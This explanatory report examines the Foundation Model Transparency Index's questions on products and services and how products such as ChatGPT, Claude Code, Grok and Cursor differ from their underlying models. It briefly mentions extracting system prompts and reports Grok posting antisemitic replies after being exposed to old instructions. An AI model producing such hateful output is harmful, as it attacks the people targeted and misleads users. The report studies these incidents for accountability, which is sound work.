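# AI Developers' Disclosures About Products and Services: Are They Enough for Accountability?

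## Who discloses what about AI models, and how does the index score it?

Companies that build large AI models publish technical papers, safety reports, rules of use and notes on each update. This material covers both the models and the products that run on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and tutoring programs. Each company largely chooses its own format and level of detail, which makes companies hard to compare. To make comparison possible, a group of university researchers has run the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI, or the index) since October 2023. Each company gets a score out of 100 for what it makes public.

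### From developer to user

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Older AI systems mostly did one job each. European Union law has a nearly equivalent term, "general-purpose AI model". *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the paper that launched the index, explains that building a foundation model takes immense amounts of data and computing, and some have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while using one takes comparatively little. So a handful of companies build the best-known models, and thousands of others build on them.

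GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, has since been replaced by newer models, but the chain from its developer to its users is easy to follow. OpenAI, the developer, keeps the model's weights, essentially a very large file of numbers, to itself. It runs the model on its servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get an answer back. Microsoft also sells access to GPT-4 through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI's API and Azure are both distribution channels. Khan Academy, an education non-profit, used GPT-4 to build a tutoring program called Khanmigo. Khan Academy is therefore the deployer, and Khanmigo is the product, which combines the model with Khan Academy's own screens, instructions and filters. A pupil who asks Khanmigo a question about fractions may not know whose model is answering.

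Other chains are shorter, or fork. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. Inflection, a start-up that the index team scored in 2023, offered its model through its own chatbot, Pi. Amazon sells access to its models through Bedrock, its own cloud service. Meta went a different way with Llama 2 and released the weights. With "open weights", anyone can download the file and run the model on their own machines, and a download site such as Hugging Face's Model Hub then counts as a distribution channel too. (Bommasani's team lumps cloud providers in with deployers. It is clearer to keep "deployer" for whoever puts a product before users, since a cloud provider may never deal with those users at all.)

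No one in the chain from developer to user can see all of a model's use. A developer can observe the traffic on its own API, a cloud provider holds the records for its own channel, and a deployer knows its own customers. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the developer normally sees nothing of what happens next. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told the index team that they lack information from deployers about how heavily and for what purposes people use their models. A developer therefore could not fully answer some questions about its products even if it wanted to.

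### The documents

Most of what developers disclose about a model comes in a few kinds of document, with rather different readers.

A *model card* is a short description of a model's inputs, outputs and test performance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. It is mainly for engineers and researchers deciding whether to use the model, but companies also include other information. Meta, for example, used Llama 4's model card to publish its estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions from training. A *system card* is usually longer and covers both the model and the safeguards around it, often with a lot of risk testing, so it is more useful to safety researchers, policy staff and journalists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for example, described how human reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse. The distinction between the two is loose, and either can omit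 basic information. Wan and colleagues complain that many companies publish a model card or technical report but leave out details such as the model's size and architecture. An outside project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has turned the labs' cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

*Release notes*, which the index calls change logs, are for people who build software on the model and need to know when its behaviour may change. *Terms of use* are a contract nominally written for the customer, but they also settle how liability is divided among developer, deployer and user. Wan's team points out that this can help a developer defend itself in court, which may be partly why all 13 companies in the latest edition publish them.

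The last kind, the *index report*, exists only because of the index. In it, a company answers the index team's 100 questions one at a time. The scorers read the reports first, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 from the latest edition for anyone to read. The team presses companies to write answers that readers can understand without consulting other documents. IBM's report, for instance, gives the numerical results of its risk tests, where another company might only have cited a technical paper.

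### Where the index came from and how it is built

Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), started the index with colleagues from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. They feared that AI would repeat the history of social media, where companies kept quiet about how their platforms worked and the harm came out later. OpenAI had just said in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would give no details of the model's architecture, hardware, training computation or dataset. They took their method from the social sciences, where a composite index, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, measures something too vague to measure directly by adding up many small items that can be measured. A five-member board, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on the design.

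The index's makers have ties to some of the companies they score. Stanford's AI institute, which houses the centre, has partnerships with Google and IBM. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of all three editions, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties, and state that the scores were final before Klyman moved and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work. IBM scored highest in 2025, which will make some readers suspicious, but anyone who doubts a particular point can look up IBM's answer in its published report.

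There have been three editions, and the one from December 2025 appears to be still the latest.

| Edition | Companies contacted for reports | Companies scored | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None | 10 | The team's own search of public sources |
| May 2024 | 19 | 14 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 23 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies; reports by the team on 6 more |

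In 2024 the index switched from searching for companies' disclosures to asking companies for them. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that a search can miss information, that a stray sentence on a website may fit an indicator only loosely, and that searching the internet takes a lot of effort. The switch also let companies add new information to their reports, which each did for 16.6 indicators on average, so the index has since 2024 partly produced the transparency it measures.

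The basic unit is the indicator, a yes-or-no question worth one point. Each has a name, a short definition and notes on what earns the point, and since 2025 also a sample answer. The 100 indicators fall into three domains that follow the supply chain:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what went into the model: data, human labour, computing, energy, money.
- Model (30) covers the model's properties, capabilities and risks, the measures against those risks, and the way the company releases it.
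- Downstream (36) covers what happens afterwards: who uses the model and in which products, what the rules are, how the company enforces them and how it watches for trouble.

Most of the questions about products are in the downstream domain, but the ones on distribution channels and terms of use moved to the model domain in 2025. A company's downstream score therefore leaves out some of what it discloses about how its model reaches people. All points count equally, so a company gets the same credit for posting terms of use, which every company does, as for revealing what its model cost to build, which only IBM and Writer do.

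The 2025 edition is largely a new questionnaire. Only 9 indicators stayed the same; the team adapted 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Many indicators became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation"; now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The team relaxed other requirements. It often asks for the top five data sources, channels or products rather than all of them. A developer that lacks a piece of information can still earn the point by admitting this and naming the party it depends on for it. A developer whose contract forbids disclosure can generally earn the point too, if it is clear about the contract. A point therefore does not always mean that the public has learned the fact in question. The new questions also make trends hard to read. The average score rose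 from 37 to 58 and then fell to 41, but the drop compares answers to two different sets of questions, from partly different companies.

### How the 2025 scores came about

The team designed the indicators from January to March 2025, and outside researchers and the advisory board then reviewed them. In late April the team wrote to 23 companies and asked each for a report. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had taken part the year before, when 14 of 19 companies agreed. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and several others declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

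The index scores each company on a single flagship model, which the seven participants chose with the index team as of May 2025. OpenAI's model was o3 and Google's was Gemini 2.5. The participants had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request.

The team wrote its own reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI so that important companies would not be left out just because they had not volunteered. It searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent do the same search. The agent ran on Claude 4, the model on which the team was scoring Anthropic. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the humans had found on 8. It did best on downstream questions, where the facts are scattered over many pages. But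 it also returned material that only looked relevant, so team members had to check everything it found.

In July and August, two team members independently scored every combination of company and indicator, 1,300 in all, and discussed their disagreements. All 13 companies, including the six that had not written reports, then received their draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. Long email exchanges and video calls often followed. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each. By the end of these exchanges, the average score had risen by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs' score had risen by 19. The team published the final scores in December.

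Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the six that did not. Part of the explanation must be that a company can report things that no outside searcher would find, such as an organisation chart. But the companies that did not write reports may also be more secretive. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a change log, where writing a report should make no difference. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5. This gap is much smaller but still there, so both explanations probably hold.

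### Disclosure, conduct and openness

The index deliberately scores companies on what they disclose, not on how well they behave. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Bommasani explains that a company earns points even if it reveals that it uses a lot of energy in training, pays its workers less than a living wage or has customers who do harm with its model. The hope is that regulators or lawmakers can then decide what needs to change. Bommasani and colleagues concede that organisations often continue bad practices unless the public or the government puts pressure on them. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 is therefore a measure of how much it reveals and not a safety rating.

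The index distinguishes transparency, which is public access to information, from openness, which is public access to at least the model's weights. The two tend to go together, and in all three editions the top scorer had an open flagship model. But in the 2025 edition, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the three most prominent open developers that year, all finished in the bottom half, while Writer came second without releasing its weights. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

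Released weights let outsiders run and test the model themselves, which no written disclosure can replace. But they help much less with questions about products, because weights don't show which apps run on the model or how many people use those apps. The developer may not know either, since anyone can run a private copy.

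## What does the index ask about products and services?

Released weights reveal little about products, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers write about them. The first two editions of the index had one direct question on this. Bommasani and colleagues called the indicator "Products and services" and asked developers to disclose "whether any products and services offered by the developer are dependent on the ...". A developer earned the point with a "reasonable best-effort description" of any ways it "makes internal use of the model in its products or services".

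A line on a developer's website saying that the model ran its chatbot would probably have satisfied the old rule, which did not require the developer to rank its products or give the number of users. The old rule was wider than the new one in one respect. Its notes also mentioned products that depend on "internal derivatives" of the model, which would presumably include a smaller or specially trained version. The 2025 questions refer only to products "using the model", so a company whose app runs on a smaller version of its flagship model could reasonably wonder whether to list the app.

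### The three product questions

In 2025 Wan and colleagues made this question stricter and added two more. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes the questions' wording, notes and sample answers next to OpenAI's answers.

| Indicator | Question | What the notes require |
|---|---|---|
| Internal products and services | Which are the "top-5 internal products or services using the model"? | Products that the developer built, ranked by any reasonable metric, with a description of the metric |
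| External products and services | Which outside companies' products that run on the model are the five biggest? | Products that someone else built, ranked in the same way; or a statement that the developer has no access to such metrics |
| Users of internal products and services | How many monthly active users does each of the top five internal products have? | A figure for each product, to one significant figure, with the period it covers |

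"Internal" means only that the developer built the product. ChatGPT is an internal product of OpenAI even though anyone can use it, and Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo is an external one.

The notes suggest ranking by number of users, number of queries or revenue. These can produce quite different lists, since a free chatbot may have far more users than a coding assistant for businesses but bring in much less money. The developer can pick the measure it prefers, so readers need to know which one it used. But the notes say only that a developer "should" describe its metric, and Wan's team was lenient about rankings because it cared more about finding the biggest items than about the exact method. OpenAI earned its point for internal products without giving a metric, apparently because the scorers took its list to be complete.

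The user figure is narrower than the totals companies tend to announce. It counts people who interacted with *the model* through the product, either in the last month or as a monthly average over a stated number of months. A chatbot that switches between several models will have more users than that. The count is given to one significant figure, so 100,000 covers anything from 95,000 to just under 150,000, and a company whose app grew from 100,000 monthly users to 145,000 would report the same number twice. Readers can't add up the five figures to find out how many people use the model, because someone who uses both the chatbot and the search tool is counted in each. Someone who asked one question all month also counts the same as someone who asked a thousand.

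For external products, a developer gets the point if it either names the top five or states that it lacks the metrics to do so. This seems fair to a company that has released its weights and cannot see who runs them, but less obviously fair when a developer sells access through its own API. Queries and revenue both count as reasonable metrics, and a company that bills its customers ought to know which accounts are the largest, even if it doesn't know what each customer has built. Wan and colleagues' general rule on missing information is that the developer should name the party that holds it. The notes for external products don't repeat that condition or require any evidence.

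The 2023 scoring was even looser because it gave points to developers that explicitly said they did not share a piece of information. Bommasani and colleagues warned that companies might exploit this by announcing their silence and giving a reason for it. Under the 2025 notes for external products, a developer has to say that it *cannot* rank them. A developer that knows its biggest external products but prefers not to name them should get no points, unless a contract forbids disclosure. But an outsider will often struggle to tell these cases apart.

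### An invented company, scored

Suppose a developer called Fennick runs six products on its flagship model: a chatbot with 40 million monthly users, a coding assistant with 3 million, a search tool with 2 million, a translation app with 900,000, a meeting note-taker with 200,000, and a program called Ward that helps 4,000 hospital nurses decide which patient to see first. About 6,000 other companies build on the model through Fennick's API. Here are three reports Fennick might write, with the points each would probably earn.

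| Report | What Fennick writes | Internal products | External products | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Millions of people love the products our model powers, and leading businesses build on it." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | It names the chatbot, coding assistant, search tool, translation app and note-taker, and gives 40 million monthly users for the chatbot. It adds that a named bank and a named language school use the model in their apps. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
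| Full | It ranks the same five products by monthly users, averaged from January to June, and gives a figure for each. It states that it has no metrics on products that other companies build. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader of the vague report learns only that Fennick has products and customers, which they already knew. The partial report is much more useful. Users of the translation app learn whose model it uses, and the bank's customers learn that its app uses Fennick's model. But the partial report earns only one point, because the rule calls for a user figure for each product and the top five customers, while Fennick gave a figure for one product and named two of its 6,000 customers.

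The full report earns all three points. It shows that the chatbot has more than ten times as many users as the coding assistant, so a fault in the chatbot could reach far more people. But it gives readers less information about external products than the partial report does, because it no longer names the bank and the school. Fennick gains a point by replacing those two names with a statement that it has no metrics, a change that the scores alone don't reveal.

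Some of the trouble comes from yes-or-no scoring. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that developers who disclose very different amounts can all get the same point, and that a developer whose disclosure falls just short gets the same zero as one that disclosed nothing. They tried to reduce the problem by splitting complicated topics into separate questions. Fennick gets one point for its product list but none for its chatbot user figure.

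### What the neighbouring questions add

Two other indicators concern how the model reaches people. For *top distribution channels*, the developer names up to five, and it may combine two rankings, such as three API providers by monthly queries and two download sites by number of downloads. The team accepts that channels can appear without the developer's knowledge, since anyone who has downloaded the weights may be able to post them elsewhere. For *quantization*, the developer states the model's numerical precision on each of those channels. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers, so customers who pay for the same model through different providers may not get quite the same results. The sample answer in Stanford CRFM's document is a single sentence stating that the developer serves the model at 16-bit precision everywhere.

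Three more indicators are about customers. The *consumer/enterprise* indicator covers the shares of use that come from individuals and from organisations, to two significant figures. Governments count as enterprises. The developer can calculate the shares from queries or from revenue, and the choice matters here too, since consumers might send most of the queries while businesses account for most of the revenue. The shares cover only the channels for which the developer has usage data. A company that has data on its own API traffic but not on a cloud provider's could therefore report an accurate split that doesn't represent its whole business.

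For *enterprise users*, the developer names the five organisations that have used the model most since its release, again by queries or revenue, or states that it has no access to such data. For *government use*, it lists its five largest government contracts by value, but it may leave out any whose existence it has agreed to keep secret. Contracts with intelligence or military agencies seem the most likely to be left out, and many readers would particularly want to know about those. The sample answer is still quite informative because it describes what each public body does with the model, including a country that uses it to summarise legal documents in its lower courts. Developers can answer most of the other customer and product questions with names alone, without saying what the model is used for.

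Other indicators come closer to measuring the purpose and intensity of use. To meet one, a developer must disclose the number of queries per month on each of the top five channels. To meet another, it must release an anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories, though it may restrict access to researchers. If Fennick published such a dataset with a category for medical triage, a reader would have some hint that a product like Ward existed.

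The *system prompt* question concerns the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user types anything, which can change how the model behaves. The developer must publish the full prompt word for word and explain where it applies, but only for one channel. A chatbot evidently counts as a channel, since the sample answer quotes the prompt of a chat interface. Fennick could therefore earn the point by publishing the chatbot's prompt while keeping Ward's private.

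Even full answers to all of these questions would leave gaps, because no indicator requires the developer to connect its separate answers about its products, channels and prompt. A nurse who read Fennick's complete report could learn that the model runs at 16-bit precision on one cloud service and 8-bit on another, but still not know which service Ward uses.

### Why only five?

Wan and colleagues moved to "top five" because companies had been disclosing nothing on several topics. After talking with companies, they decided to ask for only the most important items. In 2023, the team had asked how many applications depended on the model, what share of them belonged to each sector of the economy and how many people they affected. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first index paper, reports that only three of the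 ten developers gave even a minimal account of the number of applications, and none disclosed anything about sectors. The average score on questions about impact was 11%, the lowest in the index.

The change makes sense because no developer with thousands of API customers could keep a full public list of those customers' products up to date, and a question that every company fails doesn't help anyone compare companies. The new rule is also stricter for internal products, since a passing mention of a chatbot should no longer be enough for a company with five or more products.

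All of the suggested metrics for a product's importance (users, queries, revenue) favour large products. Ward comes sixth by number of users, so Fennick can leave it out and still give a perfect answer, although a mistake in Ward could do far more harm than one in the note-taker. Counting users also understates Ward's reach, because its users are the nurses and the people at risk are their patients. This is awkward for the index, because Wan's team justifies its questions about products and services partly by the risks of using AI in high-risk domains. The older question about sectors would have been a better way to find such products, but no company answered it. A question about products in medicine, policing or credit, whatever their size, might identify them with less work for the developer than a full breakdown by sector.

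Small external products can also have many users in total. If each of Fennick's 6,000 API customers had 10,000 users, together they would have 60 million (less any overlap), more than all of Fennick's own products. A list of the top five would cover 50,000 of those users.

The product questions also do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. A company might use its model to write code, screen job applicants or run experiments for its next model. These uses are not products, and the index's term "internal products" does not include them, despite the name. The index also scores each company on one flagship model, and Wan's team left out developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025. A company could therefore use a stronger, unreleased model internally and still answer every product question fully and truthfully.

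### Does the index suit open models?

Within a month of the first edition, Lambert and three co-authors argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the index really measures "how well-documented a commercial product is". EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, published the piece on its blog and later revised it. The four were not neutral. They disclosed that each had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the index, or belonged to an institution that had.

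The critics start from the difference between a model and a hosted service. A model, they write, is a research artefact that people create once, describe in papers and release under a licence. A hosted service is a full product that may contain several models and extra processing, and one company usually maintains it under terms of service. The critics think questions about banning users or handling appeals make sense for a service but are nonsensical for a set of weights that anyone can download.

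The critics' main example was BLOOMZ, which was built by an open collaboration called BigScience. The index scored it under the name of Hugging Face, the company that hosted the project. The critics pointed out that Hugging Face could not know which sectors of the economy used BLOOMZ or how many people it affected without secretly monitoring users, which would have been a serious breach of trust and perhaps technically impossible. They counted more than ten questions that could not sensibly apply to BLOOMZ, and at least seven points it had lost on matters its licence covered. They rescored BLOOMZ at 87%, which they later revised to 85%, while no company in the official results scored above 54.

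In correspondence quoted in EleutherAI's revised post, the index's makers replied that developers who release weights already benefit, because openness earns them points on six indicators, including full access to the model, versioning and change logs. They added that a developer that does not store or sell user data can earn the points on user data by saying so. The critics acknowledged that their first version had overlooked the point for full access, but noted that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the same six points. On user data, they thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for failing to deny in advance everything that someone might later ask about.

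In the journal version, Bommasani and colleagues explain that they wanted to assess Hugging Face as a company they could track over time, and acknowledge that it did not build BLOOMZ alone. They also report that open developers averaged 49% on downstream questions and closed developers 43%, even though closed developers have more control over how people use their models. If the questions were badly skewed towards hosted services, we might expect closed developers to score higher. This is weak evidence against such a skew, because the sample included only three open developers, one of them Meta. It also doesn't address the narrower complaint that some questions were impossible to answer for BLOOMZ.

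The 2025 rules deal with that complaint fairly well. A developer that cannot see who uses its weights can now earn the points for external products and enterprise users with one sentence each. The team also asks for more of what researchers value, such as code that lets others train and run the model, and it accepts an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer has released the code and prompts. EleutherAI had urged the index's makers to say so if they meant to evaluate services. Wan and colleagues now come close to this when they say the index's distinctive role is its focus on AI companies as organisations. They exclude non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of businesses. That would exclude BigScience, though perhaps not Hugging Face, which is a company.

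Other parts of the criticism still apply. The critics disliked splitting one topic into several questions, which gives it extra weight. The questions about internal products and their users seem to do this, since nobody can answer the one about users without also answering the one about products. The critics also predicted that companies with staff to spare for paperwork would do best, and the companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 did score far higher, though probably not for that reason alone. Developers also still have to state what they don't know, so an open developer that scores zero on external products may be hiding something, or may just not have published the statement needed to earn the point.

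## How does a product differ from the model it is built on?

The index's questions cover one flagship model per company, but most people use a model only through a product. The company that runs the product chooses the model version, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and sets the filters. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a product can change overnight without any change to its model.

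In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks that the Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, which also affected two related products. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI described several of its layers for the index. Those descriptions date from 2025, when ChatGPT offered the model o3, but newer chatbots have much the same layers.

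### Versions, aliases and pins

"ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and the model name "o3" can refer to different releases over time. In the index report Stanford CRFM published, OpenAI explains that its API customers can use two kinds of model name. An alias, such as "o3" or "gpt-4", automatically refers to the latest release. A pin, such as "gpt-4-0613", includes a date and refers to the same version until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before retiring a version.

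If a tutoring company writes "o3" into its software without pinning a version, its pupils may start getting different explanations of fractions even though the company has changed nothing. Pinning a version would let the company keep it until its retirement date and test the replacement before switching. But pinning fixes only the model, and the company can still change its own instructions or filters at any time.

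Aliases also make it harder to tell whether a test result applies to a product. If a researcher tests "o3" in May and a parent complains in October about a product that uses that alias, the test and the complaint may concern different versions of the model.

ChatGPT users choose from a menu of models that depends on their subscription. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, Pro and Team subscribers got it immediately, while Enterprise and Edu customers had to wait a week. OpenAI publishes dated release notes, so users who check them can at least learn that a model has changed.

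### Precision and serving

Whoever hosts a model chooses its numerical precision, and customers normally can't see that choice. OpenAI did not disclose the precision it used for o3.

Precision is part of a layer that engineers call serving, the hardware and software that turn a file of weights into answers. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in this layer degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

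The most widespread fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature that would let the model take in much longer texts. On August 5, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

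The share of requests misdirected peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI that month would almost certainly have missed a fault that affected many of Anthropic's direct customers.

Another fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. To write each word, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the serving software then picks from the most probable ones. On Google's chips, some of these calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. They sometimes ranked different candidates first, and the most probable one was dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable candidates occasionally returned completely wrong ones, and the same prompt could work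 on one request and fail on the next.

Even Anthropic, the only company with access to the servers, did not know for several weeks what was causing the problems users reported. Its own evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not open its investigation until late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on Anthropic's status page, shows that the company announced on September 12 that it had found the causes. It published the full explanation five days later.

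### The system prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, showed in July 2025 how much a system prompt can matter. On July 8 it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI apologised on X and blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model but had exposed Grok to old instructions for 16 hours, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. This is the company's own account, and a differently trained model might have reacted less badly to the same instructions. But if the account is right, testing the model under its usual instructions would not have revealed this behaviour.

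The effect is usually less dramatic. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt because its newest model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no harm. It then ran broader tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and found on one test that the new line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. It removed the line on April 20.

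The company that builds the product writes the system prompt. When the product uses a developer's API, the prompt also passes through the developer's servers. Users can't see it unless the company publishes it or someone extracts it from the model. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, whereas OpenAI disclosed no system prompt to the index.

### Routers and effort settings

Some products send different questions to different models. OpenAI made this the default in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Its launch announcement described a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models answered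 their questions. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been broken for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

With a router, "GPT-5" refers to a group of models and a rule for choosing among them. API customers could choose a model directly, so a researcher who tested the reasoning model through the API would not have measured what a typical ChatGPT user got.

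Routing can also serve as a safeguard. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. These may well make the product safer, but a tester who triggers them would be measuring the weaker model and might wrongly conclude that Fable 5 itself lacks a dangerous ability.

A product can change how long the same model works on a problem before answering. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed with the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. Until then, most users had stayed on medium, even though the program explained the new default and let them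 switch back.

### Tools, retrieval and memory

A language model on its own only produces output, such as text. A product can let it do more by giving it tools. The model writes a request in a set format, and the product's software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. For example, a model can write a command to delete a folder, but the folder is deleted only if software, such as a coding assistant, runs the command. With retrieval, the software looks up documents and adds them to the input, so an answer may depend on a web page or company file that the model's developer has never seen.

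A model is easily confused with its tools. One item in the index covers how people can detect content that the model generated. For o3, OpenAI cited the hidden labels on images from ChatGPT, but those images came from DALL·E 3, a separate model that o3 could call as a tool. OpenAI earned the point even though its answer didn't mention o3's own text.

The product also supplies memory. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the product resends the earlier messages with each request. Some products also save notes about the user for later conversations.

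On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed what Claude Code sends to the model. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to drop the model's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it kept dropping that reasoning at every later turn in the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

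Users may see a note that a chatbot is searching the web or has saved a memory, but they can rarely see the whole input that the product assembled. In the Claude Code case, they had no direct way of knowing that part of the input was missing.

### Filters, age limits and regional rules

Many products check the model's inputs and outputs. For its own products, OpenAI describes filters on both requests and responses, live monitors that look for signs of hacking or biological threats, and action against accounts. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google also distinguishes the product from the model, listing safety filtering as a "product-level" measure separate from the training methods that shape the model.

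OpenAI also offers its filters as an optional tool to outside companies that build on its models, so two homework apps could run on the same model, one with the extra filter and one without. If an app declines to answer a pupil's question, the pupil usually can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters to anyone assessing another product built on the same model, because that product will have the model's trained refusals but not necessarily the filter.

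The last layer determines who may use the product, and where. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, require a parent's permission for anyone under 18 and exclude countries under US embargo. OpenAI reported to the index that its usage policies are the same everywhere. Other companies may vary theirs by region. For example, the index's sample answer describes a hypothetical model that leaves out some political content in the EU to comply with election law. This layer is the easiest to read about because the rules appear in public terms. But the terms don't show how well the company checks ages, and a user in one country can't easily see what the product does in another.

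### Cursor and its Chinese base model

So far, the company that runs the product has mostly also developed the model. When they are different companies, customers may not know whose model they are using. Cursor, a popular coding tool from the American company Anysphere, is a well-documented example.

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its own tool, and presented it as its own work. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer, read the outgoing requests, and found that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. Cursor had blocked this sort of interception for its previous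 model, and soon blocked it again.

A Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection the same day. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* quotes a co-founder, Aman Sanger, calling it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". In a March 20 statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

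Cursor became much more open after that. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* names Kimi K2.5 in the first paragraph. The full paper, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), explains that the company chose Kimi after testing candidates on coding knowledge, efficiency, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained the model further, first on a large body of code and then on simulated programming sessions with the same tools as the real product. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the base model at launch.

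Composer 2's base matters even though Cursor did so much to it. Robinson put the base at only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2, with Cursor's own training making up the rest, which is a fair reason not to treat the product as Kimi under another name. But all of that training started from Moonshot's weights, so a flaw in the base could have survived it. Before Fynn's discovery, customers who wanted to see other people's tests of the base would not have known which model to look up. A business with rules about Chinese suppliers could not have applied them, or checked whether Cursor was meeting Kimi's licence terms. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may at first have fallen short of the licence's attribution requirement.

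The omission did not mean that Cursor was sending customers' code to Moonshot. Open weights can run on anyone's servers, and Moonshot itself said that Fireworks hosted these. This was reassuring, but customers couldn't have known it before the disclosure either.

A developer may name the model a product is built on but leave out other details. For example, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the data for Composer 2.5's additional training as undisclosed.

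### Who knows what

Usage records are split up along the supply chain, and so are the facts about a product's layers.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, traffic on its own API | What other companies' products add to the model; who runs private copies of its weights |
| Host or cloud provider | Precision, hardware, serving faults on its own channel | Training data; what a customer's product does with the answers |
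| Deployer | System prompt, tools, filters, its own users | Training data; changes to serving |
| User | The answers, and whatever the others publish | Most of the above |

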